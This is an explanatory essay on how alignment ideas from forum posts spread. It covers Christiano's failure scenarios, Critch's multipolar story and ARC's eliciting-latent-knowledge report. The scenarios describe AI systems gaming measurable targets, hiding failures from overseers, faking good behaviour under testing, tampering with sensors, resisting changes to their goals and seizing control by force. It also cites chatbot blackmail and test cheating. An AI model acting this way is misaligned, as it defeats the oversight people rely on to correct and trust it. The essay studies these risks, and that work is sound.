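# How influential framings of AI alignment emerged from public posts

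## Background: the forums, and how language models are trained

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people who oversee them. Alignment researchers have often introduced their ideas on blogs and discussion forums, rather than in journals and at conferences as researchers in most sciences do. Several descriptions of the alignment problem that began as posts now appear in academic papers and in the safety work of AI companies.

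Five of these descriptions have long public histories. In 2019 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described a slow loss of human control over the future. The theory of gradual disempowerment returned to this concern in 2025. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it represents internally. In shard theory, which dates from 2022, an agent's values are many learned influences on its decisions, each active only in certain contexts. In the simulator view, also from 2022, a language model is a rule for continuing text, distinct from any character in the text. AI control, which dates from 2023, aims to keep AI systems from causing catastrophe even if they are misaligned.

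Each of the five framings is a way of describing a system or problem that affects which questions seem worth asking about it. A theory predicts some observations and rules out others, while a method is a procedure that someone else can carry out. For example, economists who call a banking crisis a contagion are using a framing, and it will lead them to look for who lent to whom. If they add that the banks with the largest loans to a failed lender will fail next, they have a theory, which could turn out to be false. A stress test is a method, and a regulator can run one without thinking of the crisis as a contagion. Similarly, an alignment researcher can adopt a method without the framing it came from, or repeat a framing for years without testing any claim.

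Publication order is weak evidence of influence because two groups can reach the same idea separately. Shared authors, borrowed methods and citations are better evidence, provided one checks what each citation is used for.

### Where the posts appeared

LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, is a discussion site whose operators describe it as a community for improving reasoning and decision-making. AI is one of its many subjects. The same team runs the Alignment Forum, a moderated site for technical alignment posts, which also appear on LessWrong. The forum opened in beta on 10 July 2018 and officially launched on 29 October, according to the EA Forum's page *AI Alignment Forum*.

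The AI Alignment Forum's operators set out its posting rules in a 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*. At the time, between 50 and 100 members could post and comment without review. Anyone else could publish on LessWrong, where a single member or administrator could promote the post to the forum, or submit it to the forum directly and wait, perhaps several days, for a decision. Working on alignment professionally was not enough to become a member; the operators were likely to offer membership only once several existing members were excited by a person's work.

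Readers then comment, and they vote posts and comments up or down. The two sites keep separate scores. The most popular of the twelve posts in *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) has 94 points and 88 comments on the Alignment Forum, and it had 341 points on LessWrong by late 2023. Moderators also curate some posts, picking them out for wider notice.

When one post links to another, the software records a link-back on the older post, much as a citation index does for papers. Raemon, a member of the LessWrong team, counted these for posts from 2022 and published the results in *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count* (2023). "Simulators", the post that introduced the simulator view, had 127, the second-highest count on the list. "The shard theory of human values" had 42, and a post arguing against shard theory had 6. Link-backs measure attention within the forums, whether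 the linking post agrees or disagrees, and they leave out academic papers.

Research groups such as the Alignment Research Center, Anthropic and the nonprofit laboratory Redwood Research also publish on their own blogs, where each group alone decides what appears. Many of these posts also go up on the forums, and most of the public argument about them takes place in the comments there.

### The yearly review

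Votes in the first week reflect first impressions, so LessWrong holds a yearly review in which users judge posts again one to two years after publication, when enthusiasm has faded and flaws have had time to surface. The site's operators compare it to peer review on their page about the review.

RobertM, another member of the team, explained the rules of a recent round in *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025). Users first cast preliminary votes, and a post needs two positive ones to advance. A month of written reviews follows, and a post needs at least one to reach the final vote. Each voter has 500 points. A vote of strength n uses n(n + 1)/2 points, so strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45. Anyone who gives the top mark to twelve posts exceeds the 500 points, and the software scales down all of that person's votes.

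LessWrong users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024 and nominated 671 of them for review, according to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026). Of these, 196 received at least one review and a positive vote total, and 50 won a place in the site's "Best of LessWrong". Only 94 people wrote reviews, and 363 voted.

Some users doubt that the review catches mistakes. One commenter on RobertM's announcement argued that a search for the best posts is a poor way to find popular posts that were wrong, and proposed an "anti-review" for the worst. Another pointed out that a post needs at least one review to reach the final vote, so whoever writes the first critical review helps the post qualify. Defenders answered that anyone can compare a post's early score with its result in the review, and that a critical review with ten or more points stays visible wherever the site features the post. Their example was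 AI control, which did well in the previous round and now appears with a dissent by the alignment researcher John Wentworth.

### How this differs from peer review

On the forums, people publish first and receive criticism afterward. Anyone with an account can criticize a post publicly, and later readers find the criticism directly under the text. In academic peer review, by contrast, an editor sends a paper to a few specialists before publication. The specialists usually stay anonymous, and many journals never publish their reports.

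The forums are also far quicker than peer-reviewed venues. The machine learning researcher Seb Farquhar says the main reasons alignment researchers avoid those venues are that reviews are slow, with a wait of about four months counting as good, and that few reviewers are experts in alignment. He still thinks that review makes writing clearer, catches some errors and helps to pick out the most important results.

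Nobody on the forums has to read a post to the end, check its proofs, rerun its code or look for earlier work on the same question. Academic referees seldom rerun experiments either, but an editor finds people who agree to read the whole paper, and the author has to answer them. In the discussion of *Review AI Alignment posts* (2023), one participant doubted that forum reviews would be good on details. The participant thought that forum comments seldom got details right, and that the typical commenter did not know machine learning well enough to judge a technical paper.

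The post *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* had already argued that deep feedback was hard to get on the forum and that conference reviewers were unlikely to look at a paper the way alignment researchers would. Such a journal now exists. Its founders acknowledge in *An Alignment Journal* (2026) that online publication is extremely fast, but find that only the most popular work reliably gets close expert scrutiny. The posts behind the five framings were popular, so they probably drew more open criticism than most refereed papers do, though the same cannot be said of the many smaller posts that built on them.

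The journal plans to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper and to print a reviewer's summary beside each article. Some of the people involved are also forum contributors. Christiano sits on the advisory board, and Vanessa Kosoy, whom RobertM praised as the mainstay of the 2024 review, is a senior editor. According to *The Alignment Journal* (2026), a conceptual argument qualifies if it is "precise enough to be wrong", and the editors will reject essays that set out an agenda without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Some influential forum posts might not have met these standards.

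### The complaint about untestable theories

The editors' condition relates to a long-standing complaint about the forums, that much alignment theory makes no prediction anyone could check before very powerful AI exists. Critics in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries raised the underlying worry when they objected that a scientist can always adjust a hypothesis to fit existing data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, John Herschel and William Whewell replied that a hypothesis gains support when it correctly predicts something nobody had yet observed.

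Around 2019, alignment researchers liked to illustrate the difficulty of specifying human wishes with a cleaning robot that breaks vases because nobody told it not to. Critics on the forums often bring up this example. Language models have since turned out to follow the intention behind a request fairly well, and the critics want an admission that this part of the problem was easier than expected. Some forum users reply that the example was only ever about systems far beyond human intelligence. The critics answer that hardly anyone made this clear at the time, although defenders have found an exchange from those years in which a researcher warned that fixes for the vase problem might fail for more capable systems.

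The fullest recent version of the complaint comes from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the blog of their AI company, Mechanize. They criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI trained with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues want a theory that also makes predictions about today's models, rather than one that only an unfriendly superintelligence could confirm, and they find none. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite cases of blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattery by chatbots as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are recognisably human failings and so support the opposite conclusion. This reply is in tension with their charge that the theory is unfalsifiable, because the cases can count against the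 theory only if it implied something about them.

Some defenders of untested theories say that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but after many half-lives it almost certainly will have. Similarly, a spectator who cannot predict a chess engine's moves can still predict that it will beat a human. Critics accept these examples but ask what equivalent of the decay law supports predictions about AI. They add that an astronomer who forecasts an asteroid impact can normally also say where the asteroid will be next month. Other defenders say that a theory of superintelligent systems does not need to predict how chatbots will behave, and that readers should judge its arguments on their merits. Still others think that the rival views make the same predictions about the near future, so the evidence that could distinguish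 them will come late.

Critics respond to this last answer with a point from probability theory. By Bayes' rule, an observation raises the probability of a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and in that case failing to observe it must lower the probability. Anyone who has become more afraid of AI by watching language models is therefore committed to accepting that the models could have turned out in a way that made them less afraid. The argument is sound, but it does not apply to people whose confidence never changed. A weaker point still applies to those people, and some defenders accept it. High confidence in a claim that is hard to test is difficult to justify, even though the claim may well be true.

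### How a language model is made

Researchers who want to test claims about alignment now mostly run their experiments on language models, which companies build in two stages.

The first stage is pre-training. Software cuts a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, takes in a stretch of this text and puts out a probability for every token that could come next. The training program looks up the token that really came next and computes a loss:

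L = −log p(actual next token | preceding tokens)

The loss is about 0.7 if the network gave the right token a probability of 50%, and about 4.6 if the probability was 1%. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

This training produces a base model. To generate text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A base model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because exam papers contain lists of questions. Predicting text well requires a lot of knowledge about the world and about the people who write. But the loss rewards likely continuations whether or not they are true, so a base model given part of a conspiracy pamphlet is likely to continue it with similar claims.

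Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin by collecting conversations in which an assistant replies well and training the model to predict those replies, with the same loss as before. They then train the model further with rewards.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and each answer gets a numerical reward. In a simple version, the algorithm changes the parameters in proportion to (R − b) ∇ log p(answer), where R is the reward, b is the average reward for comparable answers, and ∇ log p(answer) is the direction of change that makes the answer more likely. The update therefore strengthens the computations that produced an answer if its reward was above average, and weakens them if it was below.

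The reward can come from several sources. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that *The Alignment Journal* credits Christiano with originating. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns from their choices to score new ones. For mathematics and programming, a program can check the result. In both cases the reward depends on what a judge approves or a test accepts, so a model can sometimes earn it by flattering the judge or cheating on the test.

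Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. They change with every input, unlike parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. At each layer of a large model, every token has a list of thousands of activations.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact from these numbers. To build one for truth, a researcher runs the model on statements known to be true or false, records the activations h for each, and fits weights w and a constant c so that w·h + c is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. If the probe also works on new statements, the activations contain information that correlates with truth. But the model may not use that information, and the probe may have learned something that only coincided with truth in the examples, such as what most people believe.

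## 2019–2021: Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" and the dispute over it

The best-known accounts of AI catastrophe, by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, describe a single AI that improves very quickly, takes its makers by surprise and overpowers everyone else. In *What failure looks like*, posted on 17 March, Christiano (2019) called this kind of picture a stereotype. He described what he thought was more likely to happen if people fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its creators want.

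In Christiano's story, companies and governments hand over work to many AI systems, and humans lose control of those systems as a whole. Part I is about systems that pursue goals because they are easy to measure, and Part II is about systems that seek influence. Both parts assume that AI improves gradually enough to spread through the economy before any one system could take over. Forum users often define such a "slow takeoff" as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. If progress were much faster, Christiano expected something closer to the stereotypical AI takeover, with the same basic problems arising inside one laboratory.

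Christiano said that none of his concerns were new. Commenters recognised Goodhart's law in Part I (a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it) and Bostrom's "treacherous turn" in Part II (an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave). The post contributed an account of how these old worries might play out in a world already full of AI.

### Part I: goals that are easy to measure

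Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is harder to help Bob find out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between how well people can achieve goals with quick, measurable results and how well they can achieve goals without them.

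One of Christiano's pairs contrasts reducing reported crime with actually preventing crime. Suppose a city has C crimes and a share r of them reach the police records. The police can only see R = rC. A system that learns by trial and error gets credit whenever R falls, whether it lowered C or r. At first the easiest ways to lower R may be ordinary good policing, so crime falls too. As the search widens, it also turns up ways to lower r. Donald Hobson, a commenter, suggested that an AI might make the crime report forms longer.

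Hobson expected people to spot such a trick and patch it. Christiano agreed that patches would work for a while. The police might add a survey of how safe residents feel, but then the system is rewarded for making them feel safe. As the systems grow more complex, people can no longer work out the patches themselves, so they use trial and error for that too, again with a measurable target. Eventually, in Christiano's account, law enforcement maintains a false sense of security by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and intimidating citizens.

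Police departments have already gone through part of this process without AI. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives the example of CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and that influences officers' pay and promotion. CompStat at first made cities much safer, but officers later began to leave crimes out of the records. In one year in New York, the reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. If both figures are right, the ratio of reported to actual crime, r, had dropped by two-thirds, since 0.2 / 0.6 is one-third. The figures are rough because Clarke took them from a podcast, but they illustrate both stages of the process.

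Christiano expected the same thing to happen in companies, investment and legislation at the same time. People really would get richer for a while, and thoughtful observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, and he called this "going out with a whimper".

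### Part II: influence-seeking policies

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation. Training tries out huge numbers of policies and refines those that score well. Christiano worried that some policies would score well because a high score is a way to gain influence.

One reader found this circular, and Christiano answered with an example. A competent policy whose goal is to have many paperclips in the very long run can work out that doing well in training will help it get paperclips later, so it does well, and training keeps it. A policy that does what the developers intended gets the same score. Christiano did not know how often training would produce the paperclip sort of policy. The problem is more likely because many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes policies a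 little at a time, so it might settle on roughly the right goal before any policy is sophisticated enough to gain from seeking influence. He thought it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default.

Testing could make matters worse. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, then seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence, and testing selects for systems that seem nice. Such tests work only while the tester understands more than the system. Once the systems are more sophisticated than people, other AI systems must do the testing, and the same pressure applies to them.

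*What failure looks like* then describes how this leads to a collapse. Early on, influence-seeking systems sell useful services and give sensible advice. Occasionally one fails openly, such as an automated company that takes the money and runs. People fix these small failures, and may do it so well that they never see a medium-sized failure alarming enough to prompt a larger response. Meanwhile, they come to depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, the influence-seeking systems have more to gain from their position after a catastrophe than from continued good behaviour.

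A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then sets off the first failures. These put other systems in situations unlike their training, so they fail too, while frightened people make further mistakes. Afterwards, the influence-seeking systems remain and are probably too sophisticated to remove. Christiano called this "going out with a bang", but he also allowed for a quieter version in which generals one day give an order and nothing happens.

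### The argument in the comments

Carl Shulman, who also works on risks from AI, thought the post misled readers about violence. He argued that by the time of its scenarios any effective army would be robotic, so AI systems in conflict with humanity would have military force that people could not overcome. He cited a Vox article in which the writer took "influence" to mean persuasion and seemed to think the scenarios involved no robot armies.

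The text partly supports Shulman. Christiano mentioned conflict between states, a law enforcement system that seizes resources, and "lots of obvious destruction". But he never said plainly that AI systems would end up holding the means of force, and near the end he wrote about bloodless revolutions.

In his replies, Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of Part II. He accepted that the word "influence" gave people the wrong idea and that his phrase about destruction was an understatement. But he defended Part I. He thought that by rewarding outcomes that look acceptable on video, developers could probably train AI systems to avoid killing people. The videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, because the problems would involve facts too complicated for people to understand. Shulman pointed out that Christiano himself had described how an AI might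 tamper with the cameras. Christiano answered that most ways of doing so would leave hints that a weaker AI could catch, so this failure would come late.

Christiano conceded that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps in about a year, and that Part I was misleading about this. He had focused on the time before the takeover because it held the last chances to avoid disaster. After this exchange, it is hard to read Part I as a nonviolent catastrophe. The 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, by contrast, describes a loss of influence that needs no sudden takeover.

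Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, doubted that any single story could cover most of the risk. He suggested that AI-driven propaganda might make everyone effectively insane, or that groups of humans might use obedient AI to build terrible utopias. Christiano replied that these were different problems, and that he was describing only what happens if intent alignment fails. Dai still worried that readers would remember a vivid story as the main thing to fear.

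Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, questioned the collapse in Part II. He argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police each other. He added that humanity could not easily recover if every world leader launched a coup on the same day, but that does not make it likely. Dai replied that military commanders in China had become warlords at about the same time without much coordination. He thought today's leaders hold back because a coup would gain them little. Ngo thought that systems as powerful as countries could coordinate a catastrophe fairly easily, but systems only as powerful as companies would struggle to do so.

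About a year later, Ngo returned to the post for examples of influence-seeking and found it "all very vague". Christiano had written that some automated systems "go off the rails", but Ngo could not tell from this what the systems were doing, whether they needed control of armies, or how well they had to cooperate. He lowered his confidence in the scenario. This is a serious criticism of Part II because the argument for a collapse depends on these details.

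Other commenters asked what AI added to these problems. Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Part I described the present, and Tobias Baumann pointed out that human organisations also pursue easily measured goals and seek influence, usually without disaster. Christiano answered that machine learning largely consists of trying many things and doing more of what works, so it strengthens this tendency. He agreed with Baumann that this need not be true of all advanced AI.

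### Principals and agents

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) treated the scenario as a claim about principals and agents. A principal pays an agent to act for them, as shareholders pay a manager. The principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does, so the agent may earn more than it would take to hire them, a surplus economists call an agency rent.

Hanson expected rents to grow roughly in line with the work AI does. If AI did twice as much for people, it would also keep about twice as much for itself, and people would still come out ahead. He read Christiano as predicting that rents would grow so fast that people ended up far worse off than before. He wrote that nothing in the large literature on agency supported this. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find modest rents. He added that a twelve-year-old monarch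 would probably not be better off choosing stupid advisers. Hanson put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI is different.

In February 2020 two researchers published a detailed reply. While preparing it, they had asked Christiano whether his story required enormous rents. He said it did not, because ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively rich. People would also get richer, but their share of influence would shrink. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. On this view the harm comes later, when AI systems use their wealth to shape the future or to fight over it. Models of agency cover how much an agent can earn on a job, but not what it does with the money afterwards.

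The two researchers also searched for models in which the agent is smarter than the principal, and asked several economists who study contracts, but found only two papers. The literature therefore gives little evidence either way about what happens when people employ systems more intelligent than themselves. Hanson's argument counts against a story in which delegation directly ruins the people who delegate, but it does not show that a group with a growing share of the world's wealth will keep respecting the property of a group with a shrinking share.

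The exchange also clarified that Part I describes a loss of influence over the future, which can happen even while living standards rise.

### Could people change course?

Ben Pace's *What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion* (July 2020) condensed the post to half its length and the comments to less than a tenth of theirs. Pace renamed Part I "failure by loss of control" and Part II "failure by enemy action". Readers objected to the second label because the developers in Part II train misaligned systems by accident and don't set out to build an enemy. Another reader warned against thinking of the systems in Part I as narrow tools without goals of their own. Pace's summary made the debate much easier to cite, and the objections to it corrected two common misreadings.

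Clarke's post followed in September. If Part I does not directly kill anyone, it is a permanent catastrophe only if people cannot reverse it, and Christiano had not explained why they couldn't. Clarke proposed five reasons:

- Each company or government gains in the short run by using the AI systems, and loses ground if it alone stops.
- People who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions.
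- It is unclear whether anything is wrong, since every official measure is improving.
- Society comes to depend on the systems, and people lose the skills they would need to replace them.
- The systems themselves resist, by deceiving people or by opposing changes to their goals.

The colonisation of New Zealand was Clarke's closest historical parallel. Māori tribes sold land for guns and tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, so each tribe had reason to trade even though the Māori as a whole were losing land. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Trade made the Māori richer at first, and around 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. By 1872 the British had a great deal of influence over the country's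 future.

The parallel shows how a series of reasonable bargains can end in a permanent loss of control. But people will choose what to train AI systems to do, and can test and retrain them, whereas the British arrived with their own purposes. That gives people an advantage the Māori never had, at least until the fifth mechanism takes effect.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who reviewed the post for his newsletter, thought dependence and resistance were the main reasons to expect the failure to be permanent. He disagreed that AI would make institutions harder to understand. He argued that machine learning systems are easier to inspect than human brains, and that AI would mostly be replacing individual workers while people could still prevent the failure. Clarke agreed that AI was more likely to start by replacing individual workers, but expected competition to favour new kinds of organisation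 that people might not understand.

Clarke left open how bad the locked-in world would be. Humans might slowly die out, live in comfort without real freedom, or flourish while controlling only a small part of the universe's resources. Clarke thought Christiano had something like the last outcome in mind, but saw no clear reason why it was the most likely.

### Competition without a villain

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI risk, shifted the focus from individual systems to the relations between them. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published on 31 March 2021, he described processes that continue regardless of who performs each step. For example, a group of friends walking to a restaurant will still get there if one of them wanders off or a different person takes the lead.

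Critch's main example is the "Production Web". Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, faster than human banks and regulators can follow. They supply people with cheap goods, so nobody can make a legal case against them. Eventually their activity uses up things that humans need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. He retold the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep up by automating themselves. The ending was the same each time, because competition to produce was still driving events. He concluded that aligning or shutting down particular systems would not be enough, and that researchers should also study how to reduce competitive pressure and help AI systems and their owners cooperate.

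Christiano did not see why an AI chief executive would let its company's shareholders run out of air if it were aligned with them. Critch replied that the board would have told the AI to stop checking in, because checking in was slow and rival companies had stopped doing it. Every board would wish the others would slow down, but none could arrange it. Christiano considered it a central example of misalignment when an AI keeps its board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board wants.

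The dispute was partly about the word "aligned", which Critch used as a matter of degree, and partly about how much an AI system loses by looking after people. Christiano thought it loses very little. He estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income, in a world where the average is 99%, would lose about half their share of wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the loss is only about a third. Critch expected the losses to matter much more in the early years, when a slightly more ruthless company or country could pull ahead before anyone had agreed on rules.

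Shulman sided with Christiano. He argued that a handful of governments control most of the world's economic and military power, and that honest AI advisers would warn them that they were about to die. Critch was less confident that the governments would act. He saw a 10% or greater chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, and around a 3% chance at most of a takeover by a single power.

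Critch's post reminded Christiano to publish *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had written some months earlier. It appeared on 7 April 2021 and is more concrete than Part I. In the story, AI systems run factories, investments and drones that nobody fully understands, so people judge them by results. Early systems cheat. For example, an AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and an AI-run factory colludes with its auditors. People respond sensibly by penalising any fraud that comes to light later, auditing the auditors and installing hundreds of extra cameras.

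For years this works, and every system learns to avoid anything that would lead to a report of trouble. But AI systems also design and maintain the sensors. Eventually people cannot tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons except by asking another AI, which was itself trained with rewards for having no problems reported. Finally, the machines seize the sensors and data centres, replace the records with ones that will always show good news, and stop or kill any humans who try to intervene.

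This version addresses two complaints about the original post by stating explicitly that the machines use force and by giving Part I the detail that Ngo had found lacking in Part II. Christiano did not offer it as his central forecast. He had assumed that alignment was harder, society more competent, and the outcome worse than he expected, and he placed the story at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. Like Critch's story, it becomes much less plausible if either alignment or coordination goes better.

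### What other researchers thought

In August 2020 Clarke and two colleagues asked 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations which AI existential risk scenarios they found most likely. The choices included a sudden takeover by a superintelligence and both parts of Christiano's story. Seventy-five researchers (56%) replied. They disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely and were very unsure of their own estimates. Clarke and the two colleagues published the results in June 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.

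Earlier surveys had mostly asked how likely a catastrophe was. One from 2012–2014, described in Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, found estimates of around 7% among technical AI researchers and 20% among people in more speculative fields. The new survey compared kinds of catastrophe, and its results suggest that by 2020 even specialists no longer saw a sudden takeover as the default scenario. The results cannot show whether the later posts changed anyone's mind, because respondents answered before Clarke's clarification, Critch's post and Christiano's second story appeared. The scenarios also overlapped, and the organisers published only a shortened version of the results and warned against reading much into them.

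On the podcast AXRP in December 2021, Christiano guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure accounts for the chance that alignment succeeds. He thought the loss would be close to 100% if alignment failed completely.

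## 2021–2022: The problem of eliciting latent knowledge and the prize contest

In the failure story that Christiano published in April 2021, people eventually cannot tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons except by asking an AI. Later that year, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could train an AI to answer such a question truthfully. They called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

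Christiano and Mark Xu were then the only members of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. They released the report in December 2021 as an open Google document. A short announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, also went up on the forums. In it, they offered to answer readers' questions throughout the month.

### The vault and the camera

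The report's main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors, traps and other machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the machinery. The AI contains a predictor, a model that takes in recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the video the camera will record next. People rate some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video should get a high rating.

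Some actions get a high rating because they stop a robber. Others might get one by swapping the diamond for a fake or feeding the camera a false picture. The ratings depend only on the video, so nothing in the search favors the first kind. But to predict the video correctly after someone tampers with the camera, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form, so the AI already contains the information the owner needs.

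Christiano and colleagues thought that installing more cameras might fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and they disliked the idea of endlessly adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it. They proposed adding a reporter, a second output head that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" If the reporter were reliable, the owner could reject any plan for which it answered "no", without understanding how the plan worked.

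### Why training cannot tell two reporters apart

The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can easily see any theft or tampering. They watch the videos and answer questions about them, and the reporter learns to match their answers. The hope is that it will also answer truthfully in cases too complicated for people to judge.

To show how this could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues supposed that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables, each with a rule for its probabilities, joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which. For example, an arrow might run from the diamond's location to the camera picture. Someone who sees the picture can then reason backwards to the probable location. The two nets may divide up the world differently. The human's might have one variable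 for where the diamond is, while the predictor's has a variable for what occupies each point in space.

One possible reporter is the direct translator, which converts the values in the predictor's net into values in the human's net. It searches the points in space for the diamond, then gives the human category that contains the diamond's location, such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country".

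Another possible reporter is the human simulator. It takes only the video and the actions, and works out what a human who saw them would believe. (The name has nothing to do with the simulator view of language models.)

If z is the predictor's internal state, v the video and a the actions, the two reporters compute:

direct translator: answer = T(z)

human simulator: answer = H(v, a)

T is the translation and H is the human's own reasoning. But people also produce the training labels by watching videos, so every label equals H(v, a). The human simulator therefore matches all the labels, and the direct translator matches them whenever the human is right. Here are four cases for the question "Is the diamond in the vault?":

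| What happens | Human's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries it out in full view | No | No | No | Yes |
| A robber tapes a photo over the lens, and the tape shows | No | No | No | Yes |
| A robber fakes the camera picture perfectly | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes | No |

The reporters differ only in the last case, which nobody can label reliably. If a person labelled it "yes" by mistake, training would penalise the direct translator for answering correctly. If the training data includes only cases that people can label correctly, both reporters have the same loss, so the outcome depends on which one the training algorithm finds more easily. Christiano and colleagues wanted a reason to believe that it would not find the human simulator, but they did not claim that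 it would.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" mostly set labelling mistakes aside, since the tie remains even without them. It also described several ways to make mistakes rarer or less harmful. For instance, developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better.

Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), published on Astral Codex Ten, explained that the same ambiguity affects chatbots. A language model may answer that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, because that claim is common in text about mirrors. Developers can mark that answer wrong and mark "nothing happens" right. But however many answers they mark, the marks fit the rule "give true answers" and the rule "give answers the marker believes" equally well.

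### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues described their method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker then describes a possible situation in which the training would produce a bad reporter, specifying how the predictor works and how people label the data. The builder can object that the situation is inconsistent, or that the training would produce a good reporter. If the objection fails, the builder has to propose something else.

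A counterexample must be a clear failure, in which the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and uses the relevant fact elsewhere in its predictions. Under the report's worst-case standard, the situation need not be likely. No real network is a tidy Bayes net, but one could reason that way about part of the world, so a training strategy has to work for such a network. The strategy must also use only a little more computation than training the AI without it, because developers would otherwise have a reason to skip it.

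The first proposals tried to collect better labels. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and supplies the labels. Suppose people could find a hundred software flaws in the camera if they looked hard enough. If the operator exploits a flaw that an observer hasn't considered, a reporter that imitates this observer will get the label wrong. The breaker then proposes a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter does as well in training as the direct translator, but it will miss an attack that depends on physics no human understands.

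The builder might then use AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. But training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process that people can follow. For example, a model that explains why a protein folds into a certain shape could take far more compute to train than a model that only predicts the shape. With the same compute, the predictor may always represent some facts that people have not yet learned. The tie then returns, even though the human is better educated.

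Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data would not be enough by itself, and turned to penalties that depend on a reporter's internal workings. One was a penalty on complexity. Training would minimise

L + λC

where L is the loss on the labelled questions, C measures the reporter's complexity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both reporters have the same L, so the simpler one wins. At first that seems to be the direct translator. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only rules for locating human concepts in the predictor.

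The counterexample supposes a larger predictor that represents the world in a less familiar way, such as in terms of atoms or physical fields. A rule for counting the people in a room could then be extremely long. The translator's C grows as the predictor's description of the world gets further from the human's, while the simulator's C depends only on the human and stays the same. Past some point, the penalty selects the simulator. Christiano and colleagues admitted that the physics example was unrealistic, but pointed out that existing neural networks already look complicated enough to make translation hard.

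Another penalty relied on the order of the predictor's computations, in which the predicted video comes last, or furthest "downstream". Suppose a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft happens, but the human simulator can answer only after the predictor has also computed whether the rip will show on camera. Training could therefore penalize each reporter for all the computation that it and the predictor do before it answers.

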